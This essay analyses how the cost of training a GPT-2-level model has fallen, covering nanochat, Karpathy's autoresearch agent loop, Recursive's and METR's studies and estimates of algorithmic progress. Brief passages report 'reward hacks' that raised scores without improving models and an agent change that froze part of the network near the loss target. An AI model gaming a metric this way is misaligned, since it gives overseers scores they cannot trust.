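When Karpathy released nanochat, he said that Claude Code and Codex "didn't work well enough at all" and were "net unhelpful" for writing it. Both are coding agents, language models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results. In an interview that Willison quotes, Karpathy said that nanochat's code was unusual and precisely arranged, and that the agents kept misreading it as if it followed standard conventions. By February 2026 he had changed his mind about agents in general, writing that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

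In March he gave them a narrower job, with a system he called autoresearch. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes the set-up. The agent may edit a single file of training code, about 630 lines long, and gets a text file of instructions that set out its task and its limits. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a change and edit the training code.
2. Train a small model for five minutes on one GPU.
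3. Measure bits per byte on unseen text.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, otherwise discard it, and start again.

The five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Karpathy writes in the notes for autoresearch that a time limit makes experiments comparable even when the agent changes the size of the model. But the results depend on the machine, since a faster GPU can do more training in five minutes.

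Garry's List shows one run in which the agent did 83 experiments and kept 15 improvements. The agent halved the batch size to fit in more updates, lengthened the period at the end of training when the steps get smaller, and gave more layers a short attention window.

For the leaderboard, Karpathy let a private version work on a d12 for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. When he applied those to a d24, the time to GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), a newsletter summary of his post, lists the main kinds of change, including adjusting AdamW's settings, the parameters' starting values and attention, and adding missing regularization (measures against overfitting). Despite his warning in January about small-scale tuning, Karpathy wrote that these changes carried over easily from d12 to d24.

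The leaderboard price does not include this search. Two days on one H100 at $3 an hour would cost about $144, and two days on a full node about $1,150, before any charge for the agent. The changes save about $5 a run, so the search pays for itself only if people train many models with them.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of older methods for automatically searching for good model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. The first round partly supports the critics, since the agent's findings were in large part better values for existing settings. A conventional search can find those too, though someone has to specify in advance which settings to vary.

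The second round, which brought the time down to 1.65 hours, is better evidence for Karpathy. He told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a related project, and it both adjusted settings and wrote new model code. One addition, the "smear gate", blends a little of the previous token's representation into the current one. Another, "backout", subtracts some of the middle layers' output before the final prediction. Both helped, but they were human ideas that the agent carried over from modded-nanogpt.

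How well the loop worked also depended on which agent ran it. Latent Space reports that one user found Claude Opus 4.6 kept going for more than 12 hours and 118 experiments, while GPT-5.4 did not follow the instruction to loop forever. Karpathy said that Codex could not run autoresearch properly as it was then set up.

Karpathy's view changed between October and March partly because models improved, but the two jobs were also very different. In October he wanted help writing thousands of lines of unusual code, where a mistake could go unnoticed. Autoresearch needs small edits to code that already works, and every edit gets a score within minutes. METR counts the nanochat speed-ups among anecdotes of AI agents contributing to AI research, which is reasonable since they come from two rounds run by one person.

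### Recursive's single-GPU result

Autoresearch became a separate contest from the GPT-2 leaderboard. The aim is to reach the lowest bits per byte after five minutes of training on a single GPU, with no CORE score to meet. That training uses less than 1% of the GPU time of the 1.65-hour record.

In a collaboration called autoresearch@home, several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked on this task. Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, reported a better result in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, published on 11 June 2026. The company first removed some minor "reward hacks" (tricks that improve the score without improving the model) from the group's best solution, which then averaged 0.9372 bits per byte over ten random seeds. Recursive's own system reached 0.9109. The group's solution also needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's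 to equal Karpathy's original overnight result.

Recursive also started its system from a deliberately plain model trained with AdamW, which scored 1.059. The system lowered the score to 0.9344, again slightly better than the group's best. The company acknowledges that this does not prove independent discovery, because many of the published techniques may already be in the underlying language models' training data.

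These scores can't be converted into a time to GPT-2. A change that helps most in the first five minutes may do little over a run of an hour and a half on eight GPUs, and Recursive's comparison used a newer chip, the B200. Recursive's system did enter one timed contest, modded-nanogpt, where it cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.

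## What the figures show about the cost of a fixed capability

A fixed-capability cost is the price, at a given date, of training a model that reaches a set level of performance. For GPT-2's level, nanochat's leaderboard gives prices of $73 in January 2026 and $40 in March, to set beside the $43,000 of 2019. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy called the January run "a 600X cost reduction over 7 years" and said the cost was falling about 2.5-fold every year. His arithmetic is correct:

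$43,008 / $73 ≈ 589

589^(1/7) ≈ 2.5

The March record cost $39.60, which makes the fall about 1,100-fold and the yearly rate 2.7.

These rates are averages, and the price fell faster in the later years. Karpathy's llm.c run of July 2024 cost $672, so the price fell about 2.2-fold a year up to then and more than fivefold a year afterwards. The two periods aren't exactly comparable, because the 2024 model had to match GPT-2 only on HellaSwag.

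### Fewer operations and cheaper operations

The cost of a run is the number of operations multiplied by the price of each, and both have fallen. The January model took 4.33 × 10^19 operations. OpenAI never published a count for GPT-2, but Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, quotes an estimate from Epoch AI's database of models:

6 × 1.5 billion parameters × 10.7 billion tokens × passes ≈ 9.6 × 10^19 × passes

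The number of passes through the text is the weak point. Epoch AI found one paper that gives 12, citing GPT-2's authors, and another that gives 20 or 100. It considers 12 the most credible single value and 20 the average of the possibilities. Gundlach uses 10, partly because Karpathy puts GPT-2's training at about 100 billion tokens. The choice changes the split a great deal:

| Passes | GPT-2's operations | Fall in operations | Fall in price per operation | Share of top speed OpenAI's TPUs would need |
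|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 × 10^20 | 22-fold | 27-fold | 12% |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 27-fold | 22-fold | 14% |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 44-fold | 13-fold | 24% |
| 100 | 9.6 × 10^21 | 220-fold | 2.7-fold | 118% |

If OpenAI used 32 TPU devices for a week, it can't have made a hundred passes, because the devices would have had to run faster than their top speed. With 12 to 20 passes, the two parts are roughly similar in size.

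The fall in price per operation also has two parts, cheaper chips and better use of them. Gundlach calculates that the price per operation at a chip's theoretical top speed fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. For the H100 he uses Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations a second, which depends on a shortcut for tables of numbers that are half zeros. nanochat doesn't use that shortcut, so the chip's top speed for 16-bit arithmetic is half as high, and at $3 an hour per chip the fall is about sixfold. The rest came from keeping the chips busier. The January run reached about half of the H100s' top speed, two to four times the share that OpenAI's TPUs would have reached at 12 or 20 passes.

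Splitting the fall in operations between better methods and better text is harder. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost might be the product of a factor of 6 for hardware, 2.5 for fitting code to the hardware, 5 for learning algorithms and 8 for data. The last two factors imply a 40-fold fall in operations, close to the 20-pass estimate. But he offers the numbers as a plausibility check and writes that he did not examine the details, so they are not independent evidence.

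Gundlach has somewhat more evidence about the effect of data. Karpathy's 2024 model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag after fewer than 30 billion tokens, less than a third of his estimate for the original. Gundlach thinks much of this reduction came from training on fresh text instead of repeating the same 40 gigabytes. He guesses that better text, with the quantity held equal, accounted for a factor of two to four.

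### Five months on the same machine

Comparing nanochat runs only with each other holds hardware constant. In October 2025, Karpathy expected a model to need 12 hours of training on an 8xH100 node to match GPT-2. By mid-March, it took 1.65 hours on the same kind of node at the same $24 an hour, so the sevenfold drop in cost came entirely from software and data. The 12-hour figure is uncertain because he gave no score for that model.

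The drop from 3.04 to 1.65 hours is better documented. Both runs trained a d24 model, but the March run used a third less text and processed each token about 20% faster.

These figures don't give a usable yearly rate. A 1.84-fold improvement in 44 days would compound to about 160-fold in a year. But no one had beaten that record by 21 June, and over the full 143 days to that date, the same improvement compounds to less than fivefold a year.

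Much of the gain also resulted from adopting existing methods. Most of January's design changes came from modded-nanogpt, and the largest later saving came from NVIDIA's ClimbMix text.

The modded-nanogpt contest began in the same way. METR sorted the contest's 77 records by where the main idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas another 3.0 times, and newly invented ones another 1.6 times. Together these multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31 times. Only one of the first 20 records used a newly invented idea, the Muon optimizer, compared with a third of the later records.

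That 31-fold gain took 22 months, a rate of about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach gets only 1.6-fold a year from the same contest because he counts from 2019. The contest's starting model was close to the 2019 design, so entrants had years of published improvements to adopt. Counting from 2019 is more reasonable for nanochat too.

### Objections to the comparison

Uncertainty about the 2019 bill affects the total fall in cost more than the yearly rate. Over seven years, a tenfold error in the bill would change the yearly rate by a factor of only 1.4, from 2.5 to either 1.8 or 3.5. At Google's discounted price of about $12,900, the cost would have fallen about 180-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

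A more serious problem is that OpenAI was not trying to train GPT-2 cheaply, while people on nanochat's leaderboard compete mainly on price. At 12 passes over its data, GPT-2's training used about four times the operations that the Chinchilla ratio would suggest for its size. If OpenAI could have avoided the excess without weakening the model, the remaining fall in cost would be about 140-fold, or twofold a year. But nobody had published the Chinchilla ratio in 2019, and finding out how long to train is one of the ways training became cheaper. It is also unclear whether a GPT-2 trained for a quarter as long would have been as good.

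Models with equal CORE scores can also differ in ability. CORE has many questions about school knowledge, which favors a model trained on FineWeb-Edu's educational pages over one trained on pages linked from Reddit. Byrnes writes that he "would be shocked" if better data were not playing a major role, and Gundlach suggests that FineWeb-Edu may simply resemble HellaSwag more closely. GPT-2 may still be better at continuing a celebrity news story, which CORE doesn't test.

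Dividing the 600-fold improvement by Byrnes's factor of eight, to exclude any gains from data, leaves 75-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The modded-nanogpt result suggests that much of the improvement would remain without those gains, since its entrants all train on the same text and still cut the training time 31-fold.

The $73 and $40 figures also exclude the cost of research. In a July 2026 study of modded-nanogpt, METR (2026) estimated that contributors had put in about 1,650 hours by April, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records and had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six records, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. The contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. The total excludes the research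 behind techniques that contributors borrowed from papers.

So the labor behind one small contest cost nearly six times as much as GPT-2's training run, and nanochat got many of the results for free. Anyone else training a model today can use the published methods without paying to develop them. The comparison with 2019 is still fair, because GPT-2's $43,000 also leaves out research and neither price includes finetuning.

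AI agents may eventually make the research cheaper. METR let six models try to improve on a March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on a run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that a 1% gain takes $2,500 of human work, which would make this improvement worth under $4,000. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports stronger results for newer models on a related contest, which is to improve the optimizer so that training reaches the target in fewer steps. Humans had cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 cut it to 2,726, which is 82% of the human reduction.

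The figures also leave out the cost of preparing the data, part of which was for running larger models. For FineWeb-Edu, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded a sample of web pages for educational value, and a small classifier trained on those grades filtered the rest. NVIDIA assembled ClimbMix from existing collections that had already been filtered in similar ways. SmolTalk also drew on larger models, but nanochat uses it only for finetuning, so it can't affect a base model's CORE score.

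Filtering costs each user little once thousands of people share the result. But nobody in 2019 had a model that could have done the grading, so an H100 alone would not have made a $73 run possible then. Some of the fall in the price of small models depends on what other developers spent on big ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) similarly excludes distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, from its estimate of progress, because the compute in a distilled model's own final training run doesn't capture everything that went into it.

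Rental prices make little difference to the estimated fall in training cost. At about $32.50 an hour, the rate implied by Together AI's price for an October run, the January model would cost about $99 to train, and the fall would be 435-fold, or 2.4-fold a year. If both runs used discounted servers, the January model would cost about $23 and the fall would be about 570-fold.

### Other estimates of progress

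Most researchers who estimate algorithmic progress count operations instead of dollars, which excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. Nanochat's improvement is much slower in operations than in dollars. The number of operations fell 27- to 44-fold over seven years, or 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

An older estimate is higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to reach a set score halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months.

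In 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to a model's training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by:

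e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives about fourfold a year, Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20-fold, and the full range is 1 to 50. nanochat's 1.6 or 1.7 is within that range, so the two estimates don't strictly conflict. The paper also assumes the same rate of progress at every scale, which it did not have enough data to test.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give evidence against that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved less than half at every size they tried. The large exception was the change from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which GPT-2 and nanochat both use. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to meet a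 loose target for prediction error, and about a twenty-ninth to meet a stricter target, which takes more compute to reach.

Extrapolating to 2023 budgets widens the gap to several hundredfold. With the other innovations, the total improvement since 2012 is 3,360-fold at that scale, or 2.1-fold a year. For very small models it is under 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and tokenizers. The 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had only 29 million parameters.

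The measured rate of progress depends on the starting model. If developers replaced LSTMs with Transformers and then only built bigger Transformers, measured progress relative to LSTMs would keep rising even though the method had stopped improving. nanochat's comparison mostly avoids this problem because it starts from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, but it therefore leaves out the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the innovation that mattered most.

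| Estimate | What stays fixed | What falls | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | GPT-2's CORE score | Dollars | 2.5-fold |
| Same runs, without hardware | GPT-2's CORE score | Operations | 1.6- to 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach, modded-nanogpt | Prediction error, training text and approximate model size | Operations | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction score on standard texts | Operations | 2.8-fold |
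| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | Operations | 6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | Performance relative to an LSTM | Operations | 2.1-fold |

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used "considerably less". For comparison, 10^26 is over two million times the number of operations in nanochat's January run. Kaplan is describing how much better the newest models have become, so we can't use this claim to work out how much the cost of matching an old model falls each year.

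### Whether the gains carry over to large models

Some improvements from these small contests do work at large scale. METR points out that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon after it first appeared in modded-nanogpt. Gundlach finds that the contest's improvements help a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost as much as they help the 124-million-parameter model they were made for.

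Other improvements are too specialized to be of much use on other models. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, has said that some are unlikely to scale. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes that AI agents made in METR's July study and called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would accept many of them but thought they were less useful for other models. One agent saved time by freezing part of the network when the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which he rejected as too brittle. The contest did produce Muon, which is worth using on large models, but a shorter record time is weak evidence that a particular change will also help them.

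### The price of a stronger small model

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University, reports the cost of reaching a higher level of ability. The team trained 2-billion-parameter base models on RTX 5090s, graphics cards that Nvidia sells to consumers. Their targets were two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A version that cost about $4,400 beat one of them, Qwen2-1.5B, on the average of 15 tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. A $6,900 version came close to the other, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

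The cheaper version trained on 919 billion tokens, which by the usual rule takes about 1.1 × 10^22 operations. That is roughly 250 times as many as nanochat's January run, for 60 times the money. The extra operations per dollar come from the hardware and from 8-bit arithmetic. Each card cost about 31 cents an hour, calculated from the project's accounts, compared with $3 for an H100, and performed a little under half as many operations a second.

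The price is an estimate of what renting the cards would cost, since an investment firm provided computing resources. Like the GPT-2 estimate, it covers only the successful run. Some of the training text was synthetic. There is no comparable price from the time of Qwen2's release, so it is not yet clear how fast the cost of that level of ability is falling. But the estimate does show that a small laboratory can now train a model much more capable than GPT-2 for about a tenth of GPT-2's estimated price.
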